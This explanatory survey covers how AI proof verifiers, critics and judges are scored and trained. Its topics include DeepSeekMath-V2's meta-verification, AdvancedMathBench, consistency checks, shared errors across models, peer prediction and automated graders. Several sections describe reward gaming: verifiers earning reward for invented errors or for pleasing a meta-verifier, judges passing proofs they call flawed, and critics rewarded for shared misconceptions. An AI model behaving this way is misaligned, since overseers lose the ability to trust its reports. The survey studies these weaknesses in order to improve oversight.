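Experts can agree on every flaw in some answers and still disagree about the verdict. The First Proof project tests AI on unpublished mathematical problems. For its second batch, paid experts met at Harvard for two days to referee the answers. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, so these referees may have missed errors that a journal's referees would have had time to find (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

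The organisers counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, which is roughly the standard for "accept with minor revisions" at a journal. Some proofs were borderline.

The organisers did not force a decision on these proofs. Howlett reports that the best system, built by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus around ChatGPT and other models, solved "six or seven" of the ten problems, while ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five. The best system ranks first either way, but its lead could be anywhere from one to three problems.

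## Can a critic reach the right verdict for the wrong reason?

The circle is the shortest closed curve that encloses a given area. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's attempt to prove this. The proof shows that a shortest curve would have to bend equally everywhere, and so be a circle, then concludes that the circle is shortest. An expert marked the final step as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, because any whole number n above 1 is smaller than n², so only 1 could be the largest.

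Suppose a verifier rejects this proof, claiming that the final step uses the wrong formula for the perimeter of a circle of area A. The formula, 2√(πA), is correct, so the verifier has reached the right verdict by reporting an error that isn't there. A benchmark that scores only verdicts gives it full credit, because the answer key also marks the proof "invalid". But an author who trusts the critique will replace a correct formula with a wrong one and leave the real gap in the proof.

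A critic can also reach the wrong verdict after correctly identifying a flaw. In *QEDBench (2026)*, a study of how models grade university-level proofs, the judges often described serious flaws in their written analyses and then passed the proofs anyway.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, measured how often critiques with the right verdict are still poor. They had people assess critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark that counts a critique as good if its verdict is right. Of all the critiques, 81.3% had the right verdict, and 26.0% had the right verdict but were rated low-quality. So about a third of the critiques that CriticBench counted as good were poor. The low-quality critiques had the right verdict slightly more often than the high-quality ones (86% to 79%). The critiques came from models that are now old, so the rates may have changed. Tang and colleagues prefer to judge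 a critique by whether it leads to a correct solution, while FindTheFlaws, described earlier, checks whether the critic names the same flaw as the experts.

### What happens when training rewards only verdicts

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons with people's on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response that the human expert preferred. o3 counted characters and noticed that the rejected response never named the game. Its reasons matched three of the expert's four, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised the preferred response for its emojis and for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", without checking their length.

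The researchers then trained a Qwen model as a judge. Before training, it gave about 25% of the reasons that experts had given. Rewarding only correct verdicts lowered this share to 21%, while rewarding both correct verdicts and reasons that matched the experts' raised it to 37%. Under the verdict-only reward, the share of the model's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding only matching reasons also failed, because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

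The improvement in reasons transferred only weakly to creative-writing tasks that other people had annotated. The match with human reasons rose from 24% to 25% with the combined reward, but fell to 17% with the verdict-only reward. The measure also doesn't count good reasons that the experts didn't list.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards reasons

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into the same problem when it trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first had experts score model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof, listing any errors, and ended with its own score. Training rewarded it according to

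score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|.

If the experts gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the reward was 0.5. The reward did not depend on the analysis, so a verifier that scored a flawed proof correctly got the full reward even if it had invented every error it listed.

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with *meta-verification*, which means checking whether the errors a verifier reports exist and justify its verdict.

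1. Experts read a set of the verifier's analyses and rated each one 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings.
3. They continued training the verifier with a new reward, the score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. (A third factor gave nothing to analyses in the wrong format.)

When experts have scored a proof 0, a verifier that also scores it 0 and reports only real errors earns a reward of 1 × 1 = 1. If it mixes real errors with invented ones, the meta-verifier should rate its analysis 0.5, which halves the reward. If all the errors are invented, the verifier earns nothing.

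On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but it predicted the experts' scores only as accurately as before, so a test of verdicts alone would not have shown the improvement.

However, the 0.85 and the 0.96 are both the meta-verifier's ratings. The verifier was trained to earn high ratings from that same model, so it may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates. Experts could test this by rating analyses from before and after the change without knowing which were which.

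The ratings also ignore missed errors. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones, so its rating reflects the precision of the findings and not their recall. A verifier can still earn the full reward by reporting one of four fatal errors, which is enough to reject the proof but not to repair it. Analyses that report no errors also raise the average rating. If they made up half of the total and were all rated 1, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

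Missed errors lower the score reward, but a verifier that reports no errors can still earn as much as one that finds a real error. If experts gave a proof 0.5, a verifier that reports no errors and gives it 1 earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A verifier that gives the right score but lists one real error and one invented one also earns 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a model that writes a proof and then assesses it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. A fatally flawed proof with an accurate account of its errors received 0.24, while the same proof presented as correct received nothing. Human experts gave the finished model's proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition. This result is better evidence than the meta-verifier's ratings that the verifier's feedback was useful, but it doesn't show how much meta-verification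 contributed.

### Labelling proofs without people

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to label its proofs. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a rule:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports errors m times. An analysis counts as confirmed if most of these checks support it.
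3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed error, the proof gets 1.
5. Any other proof goes to experts or drops out of the training data.

Suppose n is 8 and k is 2, and two of the eight analyses score a proof 0 while the other six approve it. If the meta-verifier confirms both critical analyses, the proof gets the label 0. If it confirms neither, the proof gets the label 1. If it confirms only one, the proof gets no label.

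A flawed proof also gets 1 if all the analyses miss the flaw. If each analysis had an independent 30% chance of catching it, all eight would miss it about 6% of the time, and adding more analyses would soon make that chance negligible. But the analyses come from the same model, which may consistently miss some kinds of flaw. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that a human grader gave 2 out of 7 but a model gave full marks every time. Under DeepSeek's rule, such a proof would go into the training data labeled as correct and teach the verifier to keep accepting that flaw. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figures.

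### Scoring verdicts and reasons separately

Kong and colleagues built AdvancedMathBench partly to measure how much verdict-only scoring overrates verifiers. For 888 model-written proofs in advanced mathematics, experts recorded the first *fatal error*, which breaks the whole argument, and any earlier *recoverable errors*, which a small correction would fix. In the circle proof, a recoverable mix-up over a sign convention comes before the fatal gap. If the experts had recorded only the first error, the answer key would have listed the sign error and omitted the gap.

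The benchmark scores each verifier first on its verdict alone and then on its critique, which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compares with the experts' notes. On a flawed proof, a critique gets 1 if it finds all the errors that matter, 0.75 if it finds the main one but is otherwise imperfect, 0.5 if it has the right verdict but poor reasons, and 0 if it has the wrong verdict. gpt-oss-120b was one of the weakest verifiers in the study, but when it had the experts' notes, it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

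The table shows the scores on flawed proofs for four of the 11 model configurations.

| Verifier | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons | Share of credit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 73.3 | 55.1 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 92% |
| Average of all 11 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 79% |

Checking reasons lowered the average score by 12.3 points. A poor critique with the right verdict still earns half credit, so if poor reasons caused the whole drop, they were behind about 25 of the 57 correct rejections per 100 flawed proofs. The number could also be zero if the whole drop came from critiques that found the main error but were otherwise imperfect. The averages aren't enough to determine the true number within that range.

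Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the flawed proofs, but it usually gave good reasons when it rejected one. GPT-5.5 rejected almost twice as many, but a smaller share of its rejections had good reasons. This may be partly because Claude caught only the more obvious errors, which are also easier to describe.

GPT-5.5's mistakes on valid proofs may explain some of its lucky verdicts. It rejected about 21% of valid proofs, nearly always because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a real error. If it makes such complaints equally often about flawed proofs whose real error it has missed, it will reject 21% of those too and be marked correct each time. Its 73.3% rejection rate on flawed proofs would then be about 66% genuine detections and 7% lucky ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that three other verification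 systems also repeatedly reported nonexistent gaps in valid proofs while accepting invalid ones.

The way Kong and colleagues chose the proofs affects all these scores. They had a small open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate several times, and kept those on which its verdicts varied. This removed proofs with errors that the model always caught, so verifiers would probably score higher on an ordinary collection of flawed proofs. The 12.3-point drop would probably be smaller there too, since a verifier that sees a glaring error gets both the verdict and the reason right. But the selection also tends to remove flawed proofs that the model always accepted, and those may contain the errors that verifiers most need to learn to find. It also puts Intern-S2, which came last on the combined measure, at a disadvantage.

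Kong and colleagues also found some evidence that rewarding reasons improves verdicts. They trained Intern-S2 as a verifier and tested it on 94 new proofs, scoring only its verdicts. Its accuracy on flawed proofs rose from 51.6% to 67.3% with a verdict-only reward, and to 72.1% with a reward that also covered reasons. The difference between the two rewards is only a handful of verdicts, because the test had so few proofs. Wang and colleagues saw a similar benefit in the judges they trained. The larger one scored 82.0% instead of 75.7% on JudgeBench, a test of verdicts on hard questions.

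### Who checks the checker?

A meta-verifier can also be wrong, and so can anything that checks it. The usual reply to this regress is that each check is easier than the one before, since judging a reported error takes less work than searching a whole proof for one.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this on research-level proofs from the First Proof project. They asked gpt-oss-120b to judge either a whole proof or whether one proposed error invalidated it. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors. Some of the difference may arise because many proposed errors are obviously invented and therefore easy to dismiss.

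They built a two-stage verifier on this principle. The first stage splits the proof into smaller and smaller parts and looks for errors in each, using the whole proof as context. The second stage judges each proposed error 16 times, and the system rejects the proof if enough of those judgments confirm any one error. With the threshold set so that it wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid proofs, the system caught 58.0% of the invalid ones, while repeated votes on the whole proof caught 35.9%. Using stronger models, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held after correction.

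People can also benefit from a further level of checking. Wen and colleagues added a third level of comparison to two of the tasks described earlier, and people's accuracy rose again, from 91% to 94% in school mathematics and from 61% to 67% in English reading. That was only two or three more correct answers out of 64 than majority votes that took similar effort. When the answers and earlier critiques came from an AI model, the third level sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

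The main objection is that an error can survive every level of checking. If the first critic misses it, a meta-verifier that examines only reported errors cannot catch it. Suppose 100 proofs contain one error each, and a critic finds 70 of these errors and raises 60 false alarms. A meta-verifier then keeps 95% of the true findings and rejects 90% of the false ones. A second meta-verifier, which is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, checks the findings that the first one kept.

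| Stage | True findings | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 70 | 60 | 54% | 70% |
| After one meta-verifier | 66.5 | 6 | 92% | 66.5% |
| After two | 63.2 | 0.6 | 99% | 63.2% |

More levels can remove wrongly reported errors from the list, but they can't add errors that the first level missed. Nie and colleagues ran into this limit on Hard2Verify, the olympiad benchmark. Their system rejected about 85% of the invalid solutions, and training the second stage didn't help, because the first stage had not proposed the remaining errors.

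Higher levels of critique could in principle re-examine the work, but the models that Wen and colleagues tested rarely recovered from a shared mistake. When both answers were wrong, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B reached the right answer 1.1% of the time at the first level of critique, 1.6% at the second and 1.3% at the third. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 13.6% at the first level to 2.7% at the third. Both are small, old models, tested on questions they often got wrong. But strong models also overlook errors repeatedly. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro missed a mistake in a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, before the system built by Nie and colleagues found it.

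All the levels may also rely on the same wrong assumption. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a system in which the model under test stated the condition its answer had to satisfy. The judge checked the answer against that condition, which could be wrong. The proof-writing system *QED* (2026) guards against one mistake of this kind by comparing the original problem word by word with the statement the proof proves.

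Experts have to check some of the approved proofs from scratch to learn how many errors get past every level. If they checked 50 chosen at random and found no errors, as many as 6% of the approved proofs could still be flawed, or more if the experts also missed errors.

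## What can agreement and consistency show without an answer key?

If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one figure is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage. We can tell this without knowing Argentina's real chances. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses a similar example to introduce *consistency checks*, which look for sets of answers that can't all be right.

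A consistency check needs questions that are related in a way people can confirm, and a rule that the correct answers must obey. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela for consistency. Leela is a chess program that plays better than any person, so no one can say whether it has evaluated a difficult position correctly. But when a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning, so Leela's evaluation should stay the same. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 in about 200 of 400,000 positions. A search designed to provoke such failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

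The checks also work where people disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail, then changed the suspects' records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model denied a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record.

### Consistent answers can all be false

Consistent answers can still be wrong or uninformative. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, and never changes its answer when someone rewords a question. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that this useless forecaster would pass several of their ten checks.

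They measure the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit in their betting market is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The measure is zero when the forecasts p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% give about 0.06, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The second pair gets a larger value because small differences count for more when a forecast is close to certainty.

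Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' consistency with their *Brier scores*, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Forecasters that contradicted themselves less about conditional probabilities were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. A simpler check, which compares forecasts for an event and its opposite, was a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Some of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be better at both consistency and accuracy, and it may disappear if developers train models to pass the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

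Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why removing a contradiction can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Changing both figures to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it less accurate.

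In their experiments, an untrained language model removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained to read the reasoning behind each group of related forecasts reduced the three kinds of contradiction by 83% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

When several judges assess the same claims, the pattern of their agreement can reveal how accurate each one is, under some strong assumptions. Take three judges who mark each claim true or false. Assume that their errors are independent and that each judge is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. With only two possible verdicts, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

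agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

This becomes simpler on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfection. Let r = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each judge, and c = 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair. The equation then reduces to c₁₂ = r₁r₂, and likewise c₁₃ = r₁r₃ and c₂₃ = r₂r₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves r₁², so

r₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ ÷ c₂₃).

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the claims, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%, the three values of c are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Judge 1 then has r₁ = √(0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30) = 0.8, an accuracy of 90%. The same method, which doesn't require knowing whether any of the claims are true, gives accuracies of 80% for judge 2 and 75% for judge 3.

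Judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method also has to assume that the judges do better than guessing. It also needs many claims. With 400 claims, chance could move the 65% agreement rate by about five points either way. Even if the other two rates were exact, judge 1's estimated accuracy could then be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979 that doesn't assume each judge is equally accurate on true and false claims. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, uses them to estimate each judge's error rates, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Three judges provide just enough information for this. Their verdicts on a claim can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers because they must add up to 100%. There are also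 seven unknowns: each judge's accuracy on true claims and on false ones, and the share of claims that are true.

*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two judges are enough to estimate error rates without an answer key if both assess two populations. The judges were medical tests, and the populations were groups of people with different rates of disease. Each group supplies three independent numbers, so there are six numbers for six unknowns: two error rates for each test and one disease rate for each group. Researchers could do the same with two critics and two collections of papers, but only if each critic's error rates were the same in both collections.

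Researchers can also combine agreement with consistency checks. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimates classifiers' accuracies by treating agreement as evidence that they are right and a broken logical rule as proof that at least one is wrong. On four datasets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies.

### Estimating how many errors everyone missed

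Evaluators can also use agreement between critics to estimate how many errors all of them missed. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some of the animals in a population and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026).

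If one critic finds 30 errors in a manuscript and another finds 24, with 12 in common, the second critic has found 12 of the first critic's 30, or 40%. If it has found 40% of all the errors, then

total errors = 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60.

Together, the critics have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors, which leaves about 18 of the estimated 60. The reasoning resembles error seeding, except that the first critic's findings take the place of planted errors. The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 12 errors. Chance alone could put the number of unfound errors anywhere from about 6 to 40.

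False alarms make the estimate too high because they add to each critic's total but seldom to the overlap. If 10 of the first critic's findings and 8 of the second's were false, and all 12 shared ones were real, the estimated total would be 20 × 16 ÷ 12, or about 27. The critics would have found 24 of these, leaving about three still to find rather than 18. Takamatsu and colleagues saw the same effect in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis when they compared a text search for places that use earlier results with a complete index of those places. Only 81.8% of the search's matches were correct, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number. They point out that this follows from the algebra, because when the other list is complete and correct, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.818, or 1.22.

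Critics with different specialities also make the estimate too high. If one checks algebra and the other checks references, they will share few findings even if together they have found nearly everything.

### What shared blind spots do to the estimates

Similar critics cause the opposite problem. Suppose the manuscript contains another 40 errors that neither critic can notice. The counts are still 30, 24 and 12, and the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100, and 58 errors remain unfound instead of 18.

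The estimates of accuracy go wrong in the same direction. If 100 of 1,000 claims fool all three judges, and each judge independently gets 90% of the other 900 right, each judge's true accuracy is 81%. Any two judges agree on all 100 of the claims that fool them and on 82% of the rest, or 83.8% overall. The formula converts this to an accuracy of 91% because it treats agreement on shared mistakes as evidence of skill.

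If only two of the judges share mistakes, the formula underestimates the third judge's accuracy. Suppose all three are 80% accurate, judges 1 and 2 make half of their errors on the same claims, and judge 3 errs independently. The formula estimates an accuracy of 89% for judges 1 and 2 and only 73% for judge 3. Someone who used these estimates to choose a judge would reject judge 3, whose opinion adds the most.

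Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used it to estimate error rates for pairs of language models judging the sentiment of film reviews. Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is, so the lower error rate is the maximum possible rate of shared errors. In 51 of 78 pairs, the true rate of shared errors was above the estimated maximum.

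### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of nine models provides. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, they judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and calculated

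effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine votes. With perfect correlation, they count as one. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to fewer than 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

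Even when all nine models gave the same answer, as they did for 319 of the 1,000 pairs, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Independent judges as accurate as these models would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Kohli treats the majority opinion as the right answer, and people often disagree about such sentences. A few of the 29 unanimous answers counted as wrong may therefore be defensible, but they could hardly account for the whole gap.

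Choosing models from different developers may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether claims were true from 15 models' internal activations. The correlation between two classifiers' errors was 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different ones. But the share of false claims that both classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often two classifiers are wrong together also depends on their individual error rates, which varied considerably between models.

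*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, more worryingly, that models with higher accuracy tend to make more similar errors. It also found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection between the models. The AI reviewers of *Nature*-family papers described earlier likewise repeated one another far more than human reviewers did.

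Looking at models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, measured how often every model failed on the same question. For open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs would predict. It almost never happened on multiple-choice tests, even with the same science questions. Luck partly explains this, since when so many models guess among a few options, at least one is likely to guess correctly. Critiques and proofs are open-ended, so the results for open-ended questions are probably the better guide.

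Consistency checks can expose some of these shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and asked models about them separately. Two models that both accept both claims must have made the same mistake, but the check can't distinguish two models that accept only the false claim from two that are right. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. This share is smaller when models are more consistent, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts alone can't show how many shared errors remain.

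### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

Judges may also be careless or dishonest. *Peer prediction* gives them a reason to be careful and honest by rewarding each report for how much it helps predict what someone else will report.

Consider two critics who examine the same proofs without talking to each other, each reporting "flawed" for 30% of them. When the first reports a flaw, the chance that the second will do so rises from 30% to 70%. When the first reports none, it falls to about 13%. A common rule pays the first critic

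ln(probability of the second report, given the first ÷ probability of the second report beforehand).

If both critics report a flaw, the first earns ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. If the second reports none, the first loses the same amount. A critic that has noticed a flaw can therefore expect to earn 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.34 by reporting it. If it hides the flaw, it can expect to lose about 0.53, because the second critic will probably report it. A critic that reports at random earns nothing on average, because its reports don't help predict anything.

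This works if the other critic is honest and both critics notice the actual flaw. If both instead call every long proof flawed, their reports will predict each other perfectly, and they will receive higher rewards than honest critics who sometimes disagree. Two models that learned the same misconception would also be rewarded for it, even without colluding.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer prediction on language models that had not been trained to earn its rewards. Average scores rose with accuracy across subject areas, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones across 85 areas. The study uses size as a stand-in for reasoning quality, assuming that larger models in a family usually reason better. These averages suggest that peer prediction can help rank models, but they don't show that a high-scoring answer is correct. The ranking could also fail if the strongest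 model correctly answers questions that none of its peers can, because its answers would then predict theirs poorly.

### Testing models on unsolved questions

*UQ* (2025) is a benchmark of questions that nobody is known to have answered. Since there is no answer key, other models screen the answers. Under one screening prompt, the model must first work out at least a partial solution of its own, then compare the answer with it. It must reject any answer that contains an error, solves only part of the question or merely says the problem is open.

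On very hard questions, most answers are wrong, so even a fairly good screen can let through more wrong answers than right ones. If 20 of 1,000 answers are right, and a screening model accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it will pass 16 right answers and 98 wrong ones. Requiring three such models to accept an answer would cut this to about 10 right answers and one wrong one if their errors were independent. But if the models tend to accept the same wrong answers, most of the 98 could still pass. A screening model that can't solve the question may also make the same mistake as the model that answered it.

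In February 2026, Marro and colleagues proposed a way to rank models without deciding whether each answer is true. They let an answer stand as long as no critic has made an objection to it that survives scrutiny, and they call such an answer *critique-resilient*. Their test works like this:

1. One model writes a mathematics question along with its own answer. A second model may object that the answer is wrong or the question is badly posed. If the objection holds up, the question is dropped.
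2. The second model answers the question or gives up, in which case it loses.
3. The first model accepts the answer or writes a critique, which can say that the answer contains an error or leaves out steps needed to check it.
4. The two models may debate the critique, and the models not involved in the dispute vote on it. A unanimous vote is final.
5. If the vote is split, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science rules on the disputed point alone.

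Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote questions on 44 areas of mathematics and answered one another's. The human rulings took about 90 hours. Marro and colleagues then estimated each model's strength, s, and each question's difficulty, d, from the results, using the formula

chance that the answer stands = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − s)).

A model whose strength equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding on it, and a model whose strength is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance. Difficulty is estimated from how often models fail on a question, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard.

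The resulting ranking was similar to those from three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. This is encouraging, but the models ranged from very weak to very strong, so it was easier to put them in roughly the right order. The ranking also stayed almost the same when GPT-3.5 or another model made the rulings instead of people, which fits the idea that a narrow dispute is much easier to judge than a whole answer. But the people were allowed to use language models, so some of this agreement may come from similar sources.

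Errors that the models share can still go unnoticed at two points. A unanimous vote by the models settles a dispute without any human check, although Kohli's unanimous panels were wrong about 9% of the time. And if the first model accepts a wrong answer, no dispute arises and nobody checks the answer again. A question that leads every model to the same plausible mistake would therefore appear in the results as an easy one that every model got right.

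## When can a computer or a later outcome settle the matter?

If every model accepts the same wrong answer, asking more models won't reveal the mistake. Running a program can expose an error that all the models missed, because their approval doesn't change its output. A computer can also check a proof step by step, and people can usually find out later whether a forecast came true. These checks don't depend on whether a reader finds the work convincing, but people still have to decide what to check.

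### Running the work

When a program passes a test, it has given the expected result for one input on one computer. Suppose a function should return the median of a list but returns the middle item without sorting the list first. It passes a test on the list 1, 2, 3 and would pass a thousand more on lists already in order. On the list 3, 1, 2, it returns 1, although the median is 2. That single failure proves the function wrong, provided the test's expected answer is right.

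Automated tests can reject correct answers. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source software and runs tests on their fixes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

One test loaded a function called "get_annotation", so models failed if they solved the problem without creating a function of that name. Another task described only one fault, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three. OpenAI explains that models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

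The faulty tasks made up at least 16% of the benchmark (0.276 × 0.594). If their tests had rejected every correct solution, a flawless model would have scored at most 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. A model could score higher if it had seen the original solutions in training and knew which names to use. OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen some of its material.

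Tests can also pass wrong work. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined programs that grade AI agents on office tasks such as writing financial memos. The researchers work for Scale AI, which builds such graders. They had coding models write 603 grading checks, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. Then they changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks.

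None of the 38 graders failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because they averaged the error with everything that was right. If a grader checks 20 equally weighted items, a memo with only the total wrong still scores 95%. Shi and colleagues recommend failing any document whose main figure is wrong, and testing each grader on a document with a planted error before using that grader.

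Programs at least grade consistently. Shi and colleagues gave a model three identical copies of one document, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score. But a faulty program will make the same mistake every time.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. For example, the claim "the sum of two even numbers is even" can be stated formally as "for any whole numbers m and n, if m = a + a and n = b + b for some whole numbers a and b, then m + n = c + c for some whole number c."

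1. The proof takes the a and b that the assumptions supply.
2. It proposes c = a + b.
3. It must now establish that (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b), so it cites earlier theorems about reordering sums.
4. The kernel confirms that those theorems apply and that the result is exactly what the statement requires.

If the proof had used c = a × b instead, step 3 would have needed a false equation, and the kernel would have rejected the proof. Longer proofs work the same way. The Chinese science outlet 果壳 reports in *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) that a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of code, which a computer checked line by line.

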